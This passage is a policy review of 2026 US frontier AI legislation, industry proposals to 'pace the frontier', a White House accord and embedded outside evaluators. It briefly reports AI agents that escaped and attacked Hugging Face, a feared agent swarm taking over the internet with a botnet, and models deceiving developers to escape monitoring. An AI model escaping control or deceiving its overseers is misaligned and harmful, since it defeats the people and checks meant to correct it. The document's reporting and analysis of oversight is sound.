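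### How the forecasts fared

The incidents of 2026 did more than Leicht expected. He had been convinced that "warning shots", alarming incidents that stop short of disaster, would not do enough for frontier safety legislation. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls unprecedented. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), had helped expose the flaw in Blackburn's 2025 compromise. By his account, the White House, after months of dismissing the national security risks of AI, issued an order creating a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models for offensive cyber abilities before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department went further, using its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a related model.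 In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

These events gave both camps a reason to want a law. Bullock objected that officials had improvised, on doubtful legal authority and without due process for the company. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a newsletter article that defends preemption, likewise attributes both parties' growing interest in a bill to the "opaque" blocking of models. Leicht had not anticipated this. Without a deal, accelerationists in 2025 faced a quiet federal government and some annoying state laws, but by mid-June 2026 they also faced a Commerce Department that could take a product off the market overnight.

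Leicht's forecast about money also did poorly. Public First, the safety side's network, reportedly outspent Leading the Future. It backed far fewer congressional candidates, though, so Leicht was right that it could not be active in every race. Any threatening phone calls would be private, so their effect is hard to judge, but members of both parties kept writing frontier safety bills through an election year.

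### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that Mythos had persuaded her. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill.

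Its 45 sections ranged well beyond frontier safety, into AI lessons in schools, labor-market data and computing power for researchers. One would have made employers give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor". The frontier provisions applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only to developers with revenue above $50 million. The heaviest duties fell on large frontier developers, a category that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as close to the one in the state laws. The main provisions were these:

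- Large developers publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their model weights from theft and decide what to release. They review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days.
- All covered developers publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it or before.
- Developers report critical safety incidents to CAISI, the government's AI testing office, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
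- Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, large developers hire a licensed outside auditor to check their compliance and judge whether their precautions are adequate.
- CAISI leaves the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate, and receives $100 million a year to license the auditors and run the reporting system.

Unlike SB 53, the draft made incidents reportable even if they caused no harm. But it omitted one kind of incident that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Lawyers disagreed about whether the penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, were heavier than the states'. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes them as a vast expansion of what the states allow. The Future of Privacy Forum thought they might be milder, because the state laws do not clearly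 limit a company to one penalty a day for a continuing violation.

Bullock valued the audits and the power to write rules most. In Illinois, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency that could license auditors, revoke their licenses and ban conflicts of interest might prevent that. It could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. A company can satisfy SB 53 with a framework that has almost no substance, and Bullock's example is xAI, whose framework he calls "barebones".

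He also found gaps. CAISI could punish a developer that failed to hire an auditor or withheld records, but it was unclear what would happen to one that hired an auditor and ignored the findings. Whistleblowers had protection only if they reported a violation of federal law, but a company can create a serious danger without breaking the law. The whole plan also depended on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety.

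In exchange for these rules, states would for three years lose the power to make or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud law, would survive, as would rules on what happens after a model is deployed.

### Development, deployment and an Idaho chatbot law

The sponsors wanted Congress to govern how companies build models and the states to govern how people use them. The draft defined a model as its weights, the numbers a system learns in training. It defined "development" as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing what to train it for, training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

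Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is a good test case. It requires operators, the people or companies that offer a chatbot to the public, to make certain disclosures, have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, protect minors, and provide account and privacy tools. On a plain reading, these requirements all concern deployment.

Critics of the draft doubted that a court would rely only on the plain reading. Bullock pointed out that "specifically regulating" appears in no earlier preemption law, so judges would look to cases on similar wording, where they have often asked what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law had put beyond the states' control. By the same logic, if an operator could realistically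 obey Idaho's law only by retraining or fine-tuning its model, the law might count as regulating development. Bullock said only that the Idaho law might be preempted, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group, was much surer about laws of this type. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argued that the only way to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm is to train the model differently.

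Defenders replied that operators have many other ways to comply. Out of Control lists filtering the chatbot's output, giving it standing instructions, routing a user in crisis to a person and adding parental controls. Many chatbot companies do not train their own models and could not retrain one. The draft also expressly protected state rules on any product that incorporates a model, and the Idaho act creates no liability for a model's developer when another company's chatbot breaks the law.

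The defenders have the better argument about Idaho's law as written, because it asks for protocols and tools that an operator can supply without changing the model's weights. ARI's "only way" is too strong, since companies routinely filter chatbots' answers. But no filter is perfect, so if another state required that a chatbot never encourage a child to harm herself, a company could argue in court that only retraining would satisfy the law. That argument would be more convincing against a stricter standard, so the draft might have endangered demanding chatbot laws even if it spared mild ones.

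Much of the remaining dispute concerned the word "model". Bullock repeatedly wrote that the draft would override laws regulating "AI development", but its text says "model" each time. A Texas law forbids people to develop an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override that provision. Out of Control answered that Texas regulates systems, the products people build around models, and that the state cannot seek civil penalties over a system nobody has deployed. Both agreed that the draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and probably parts of a California law on documenting training data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, reported that the state frontier laws would survive.

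The uncertainty itself would have put the states at a disadvantage. The state lawmakers who wrote to Congress in June to oppose the freeze warned that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. A lawsuit can last for years, so a state might have won its case just as the three-year freeze ended.

### Who turned against the draft

Bullock called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". The Washington Examiner reported opposition from industry, civil society groups and labor.

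ARI argued that workers stood to lose state protections, their main defense against unfair hiring software and automated wage cuts. It also argued that a model that holds wages down can be fixed only by intervening in its training. This overstates the danger somewhat, because a state could still regulate the employer who uses the model. ARI's argument about civil rights is harder to answer. Most biased systems are biased by accident, and the records that would prove the bias belong to the developer. If a state cannot require developers to keep or disclose those records, its ban on discrimination may remain law but be very difficult to enforce.

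ARI objected that the draft contained no substantive safety requirements for models and still stopped the states from writing any. It said it would not oppose a federal framework merely for being modest. Although ARI is a safety group, its memo covered civil rights, labor, children and artists before frontier risk. Leicht had predicted that loyalty to allies would make it harder for such groups to accept a deal, and ARI acted as if that were true.

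Other safety groups and progressives split along similar lines:

- Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had signed the Humans First letter to Trump in May, appreciated the attempt but wanted states to "continue to lead on AI protections".
- Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up child-safety, civil rights and consumer laws for nothing.
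- The co-chairs of House Democrats' own AI commission, among them Ted Lieu of California, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reported. Lieu had previously led a House task force on AI together with Obernolte.
- Progressives in Trahan's home state pushed back against her, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

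The draft's supporters had to answer people who thought it did too little and people who thought it overrode too much, often in the same organization. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) opened with a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Industry would have had three years without new state rules on models, but a federal agency could have written rules indefinitely. In a statement in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, defended it as a clear national standard that left states and parents able to protect children.

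Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had published, but he thought that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. His main concern was that the freeze would block laws that states had not yet written. As models improve, legislators in 2027, 2028 and 2029 will probably be willing to pass rules that were politically impossible in 2026. Congress had also found it so much harder than states to pass AI laws that a mediocre federal rule might have stayed in place for a long time. Bullock proposed a one-for-one exchange, in which Congress would override only state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. He predicted that if the sponsors made that limit clear, an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral.

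Bullock and Leicht disagree mainly about how broad the preemption should be. Leicht thought it had to be broader than the safety rules, because breadth was what accelerationists would get in return for accepting those rules. Bullock thought it made no sense to threaten child-safety laws, which have powerful defenders, in a bill that offered nothing on child safety. The moratorium's defeat supports Bullock, since its breadth united its opponents. But if he is right, accelerationists can get only narrow preemption, and they may not think that is worth accepting federal safety rules.

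### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill kept the frontier provisions, with considerable changes, and left out those on schools, layoffs and other subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes its terms.

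| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Large developers, defined much as in state law | "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditor every six months | Annual compliance audit for large developers, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier for very large ones |
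| Power to stop a model | Court injunctions for violations | Emergency orders from the commerce secretary |
| State laws overridden | Any law specifically regulating the development of a model | New obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
| State laws spared | General laws and rules on what follows deployment | General laws, rules on use and deployment, protections for minors, and the state's own purchasing |
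| Duration of the override | Three years | No end date |

The emergency orders are the biggest addition. If the commerce secretary finds in writing that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary may suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary must make a fresh finding to renew it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million per violation per day. The orders give safety advocates something that SB 53 lacks, but they also protect companies, because no federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. That limit might reassure a company that saw Fable 5 disappear in June.

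Section 9(b), the preemption clause, bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas listed in the table. Despite the word "new", Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at existing statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause would have overridden the safety plans and incident reports required by Utah's HB 286, but probably not the child-protection plans.

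The bill comes close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had asked for, so the response to it is a fair test of his prediction, which was about half right. Nine organizations praised the bill in a release from Trahan's office. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, the advocate Nat Purser, who had doubts about the June draft, called the new version the strongest AI safety proposal to date and credited its narrower preemption and auditing rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) remained unpersuaded. It welcomed the power to halt a deployment but objected that the preemption had no expiry date and that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and ARI doubted that companies eager to release a model would make that calculation honestly.

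The revision also changed which groups stood to lose most from the deal. Under the June draft, unions, artists and child-safety groups feared for their own state laws. Section 9(b) leaves most of those laws alone but permanently stops states from going further on catastrophic risk, the subject that matters most to safety advocates. It resembles the narrow moratorium that the newsletter Transformer thought would have passed in 2025. Yet Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, whose own causes the FRONTIER Act mostly spared, were among the 19 organizations that joined ARI in a September letter to Senate leaders asking Congress to let states set stricter rules. Some members evidently stayed in the old alliance after most of their own reasons for fear had gone.

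The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in early September.

### The Senate talks

Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who had written the moratorium's final versions, were negotiating a different bill with their Democratic colleague Amy Klobuchar. Their proposal would have created a "duty of care", requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, according to Senate aides quoted in Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. In return, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such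 as AI helping with nuclear or biological weapons.

A duty of care goes further than the FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules, because a company could publish everything and still breach the duty. Cruz's willingness to discuss one shows how much more supporters of preemption had to concede than they did fifteen months earlier. The override on offer was also much smaller than the one he had sought in 2025.

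*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce a bill within a week. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly raised concerns the day before. The dispute was over how far the legislation should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Cantwell had already called for a national standard in January, when she and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, said it should take account of state laws, according to Nextgov's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard* (2026). She was not one of the three main negotiators, but a bill that needs 60 votes can't easily pass if the minority's senior member on the committee objects.

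By 14 September the negotiators were discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand evidence of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. That same day Trump said that existing powers were enough. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* took this as a hint that he would not sign new rules. If so, a Republican senator who compromised would have upset allies for a bill with little chance of becoming law. The financial news service Newsquawk also relayed a Punchbowl News report that the three senators had been close to a proposal when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and supported the Illinois audits, so even the developer friendliest to regulation could object once senators settled on particular wording.

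The calendar made this harder, because the Senate expected to sit for only three weeks before the election and the House for only one. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

### From a ceiling to a floor

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in place. The new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. Politico reported that Trahan might advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, as Lau and colleagues noted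 on 1 December.

A floor is easy to apply when a state law differs from the federal one only in degree. If the final bill kept the June draft's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, the 72 hours required in New York and Illinois would clearly be more protective. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another, such as by requiring more thorough audits from fewer companies. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and the outline left open who would judge such cases, a question Broadband Breakfast raised.

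The larger difficulty is that developers would take on federal audits and emergency orders and still have to obey the strictest state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of CCIA, the technology trade group, said that companies wanted one harmonized standard and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argued that a federal floor could provide a common standard if Congress matched the strongest protections that any state had adopted, and that courts could resolve direct conflicts in the ordinary way. Under Butler's plan, companies would have to meet those protections nationwide, and the rules would stay uniform only until some state passed a stricter one.

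Trahan's move confirms part of Leicht's forecast. In late 2025 he thought accelerationists would not be as publicly powerful again for some time, and a year later the leading House bill offered them far less preemption than the June draft had. Safety advocates who refused the earlier terms were right to expect better ones. Leicht also predicted that other causes would crowd out frontier safety, but the main House AI bill still concerns catastrophic risks from the largest models. His warning about one-party bills remains the most serious. Even the new Senate cannot pass a bill without Republican votes, and a bill without Obernolte lacks the Republican who did most to find common ground. The federal privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 also ran into the question of whether states could go further.

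In early December 2026 the United States still had no federal frontier AI law. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January expires, so Trahan will almost certainly have to reintroduce hers. At the 1 December panel Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had helped to stop, proposed a division of labor similar to the one in the July bill. The federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states would handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He still planned to reintroduce his own frontier bill in Utah's next session without waiting for Congress to agree.

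## AI company leaders agree to slow down and differ on how

While Congress negotiated, the people who build the largest AI models began publicly asking for a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of several rival companies quickly said they agreed. Both texts came after OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

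### The employees' letter

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces the next generation of AI. The signers noted that the leading companies think they could be close to it.

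In a sentence that Reece (2026) quoted on his blog, the letter's signers wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to slow down. The 2023 pause letter had called for an actual halt, so signing it meant accepting that the danger was already serious enough to justify one. This letter is open both to people who expect to need the option within a year and to people who doubt that anyone will ever use it.

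On the first day 1,134 people signed the letter, 267 of whom withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The count later reached 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had also helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore better evidence of what the companies were willing to say than of any revolt among their staff.

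The signers acknowledged that a lab would lose too much by slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in its title. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but each does worse if it slows and the others don't. Companies have little reason to trust a rival's promise unless somebody can check it, so the dispute soon moved from whether to slow down to who would do the checking.

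The companies did not agree on everything that affects the pace. Anthropic had not signed another open letter that July defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei repeated his fears about misuse and about authoritarian governments overtaking the United States, though the company denied ever seeking a ban, Willison noted. Open weights matter for pacing because a developer that delays its next model still can't take back weights it has already published.

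### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further than the letter. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. First, he thought progress had sped up drastically since about that summer because AI was helping to build AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

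His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks already work with resident supervisors in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
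3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei distinguished pacing from a pause. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought the 2023 proposal to pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about it from current models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

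In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic, the company behind the proposal, was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked why the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's plan partly meets this objection, since its first step is meant to let outsiders check the companies, and Amodei called on governments to make it compulsory. The objection is stronger against the second step, where the companies would help decide how fast is too fast.

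### What the others agreed to

Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

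Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Both men can call their position pacing, but Amodei's would change what companies do in the lab, while Musk's would only change what they release. The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so delaying a release would not have prevented it. Nor would a delay stop a company from using an unreleased model to build a stronger one, which was Amodei's first concern.

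Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On that view, each company can judge for itself when to wait, and the prisoner's dilemma is not severe enough to prevent it from waiting.

President Trump rejected the idea. Alberto quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", and at the end of the month he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. The charge is self-interested, but Amodei had given it some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted any slowdown to preserve the lead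 of the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on chip exports to China. A government has little reason to join a pause if it expects the other side to use it to stay ahead. The employees had asked for an international effort without attaching those conditions to their central request.

The leaders also differed over whether to compel companies. Amodei wanted laws but expected them to take too long, so he proposed that companies set voluntary standards in the meantime. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone. It did not commit to slowing its progress alone, which Amodei placed in the second step, for all companies to take together. Evaluators reduce a company's privacy, but slowing down alone could lose it the lead, which probably explains why the first step drew a matching pledge within a day and the second did not.

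### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Companies that agree with each other to slow down might break competition law, though a company that slows down alone does not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among rivals to make less of a product or release it later is close to the textbook example. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

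A good motive may not protect such a pact from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their profession's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, because Congress had already decided that question when it passed the Sherman Act. AI companies that argued in court that they had slowed down to protect humanity would be making the same argument about a larger danger.

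Support from government officials may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust liability either. The oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) had bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling, and they argued that federal officials had known about it and gone along. The Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity, so AI companies would need more than informal encouragement from the White House.

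Some kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Rivals may lobby together for a law that slows them all, since the courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the petitioners hope to restrain competition. Agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities is also fairly safe, because courts normally weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition. Agreed limits on how much computing power each company may use, or on how soon it may train its next model, carry the most legal risk, but they would also do the most to slow the development of frontier models.

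Congress could solve the problem by exempting pacing agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. Officials used it this way for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the act probably couldn't cover an agreement to slow AI research, since Congress wrote it to increase production of what the country needs.

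### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump brought technology executives to the White House, and six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. They were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, a main donor to the industry's super PAC network. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

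The signers accepted four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix whatever problems it finds.
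3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that managers deal with them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They added that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go, although Amodei had called for a slower pace 17 days before he signed. Trump had already rejected a slowdown and could hardly have signed a text that included one. The accord kept only outside evaluation from Amodei's plan, in a weaker form that requires "independent assessments" but not employee-like access.

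National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists other gaps in the accord. The signers did not specify who counts as independent, how an auditor should test a company's controls, or whether the public will see the results. They did not decide what the board committee must do if an auditor finds something serious. They put no agency in charge and set no legal penalties for companies that ignore the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

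Supporters of the accord interpreted it in opposite ways. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg, who had just implied that no industry-wide slowdown was needed, called it "a significant positive step" (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Sacks could treat the accord as a substitute for a law and Amodei as the first draft of one, because it mentions codifying the steps but sets no date for a decision.

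### What the evaluators got

Anthropic was the first to act. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate frontier AI. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it is not an obvious choice for an auditor that might have to tell the public a model is unsafe.

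METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack, is a more convincing choice of evaluator. It began work inside Anthropic in October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and will publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, is another evaluator. Anthropic's criteria include independence, meaning among other things that evaluators hold no equity in the firm they assess.

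Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that METR's six-person team could not audit a frontier lab and would spend most of its time keeping up with the lab's documents. He also argued that the banking comparison works against the company, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure. Krell's firm sells security work and has an interest in more of it, but his point about the team's size is hard to dispute. A small team can still find a serious problem if it chooses well where to look, but it can't vouch for the parts it hasn't examined.

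OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November, with four outside groups. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's job looked like contract work.

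| | Amodei's proposal, which Altman promised to match | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ongoing and employee-like | Employee-like for METR, by Anthropic's account | Set for each assessment; Apollo's covers agreed claims, models and periods |
| Length | Ongoing | Accenture investment planned over five years | A first phase; four months for Apollo |
| Contact with staff | Comparable to an employee's | Evaluators can speak directly to employees, Anthropic says | Apollo may speak to approved staff and suggest others |
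| Reporting | Evaluators report incidents | METR publishes its risk assessments | Assessors publish after OpenAI removes confidential material |

The limits on talking to staff drew the most criticism. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer worried about management would probably hesitate to make contact. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. By her reading, only two of the four groups can talk to employees at all.

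Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He had a grievance, but he also knew what evaluators need, having been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluation, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list.

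The publication terms are better than they first look. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know where something was missing.

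Apollo's position shows how little bargaining power evaluators have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued on 29 September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, because tests on a finished model could not have caught a problem like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted considerably less access and called the pilot an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator that refuses a company's terms gets no access, and the company can invite another.

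OpenAI presented the program as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz was glad the program existed and hoped it would grow, but he noticed that it did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September and took this as a sign of retreat. OpenAI may well have kept its word under the accord, which asks only for an independent evaluator and is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge.

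Two companies account for most of what is known about embedded evaluators. Much of the industry's testing was still happening in-house in mid-November, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

### Amodei's second essay

In November Amodei shifted his emphasis from voluntary steps to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves without people in control), and pacing of the frontier more generally. He reported that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed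 companies could build it safely.

A speed limit set by statute would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Companies would also no longer have to fear that their rivals might cheat, provided the evaluators had enough access to notice. But Congress and the president would have to be willing to impose the limit, and two months earlier Trump had refused to slow the industry.

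Amodei argued that Anthropic's place in the race pulls rivals toward better practices, but conceded that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the benefit did not justify the speedup, because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate and thinks a company can set an example from second place. He also reported that Amodei offers the five elements as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state laws. This puts Anthropic closer to the safety groups that want states free to go further than to the trade groups that want one national standard.

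## The 1994 wiretap law and the split of the Electronic Frontier Foundation

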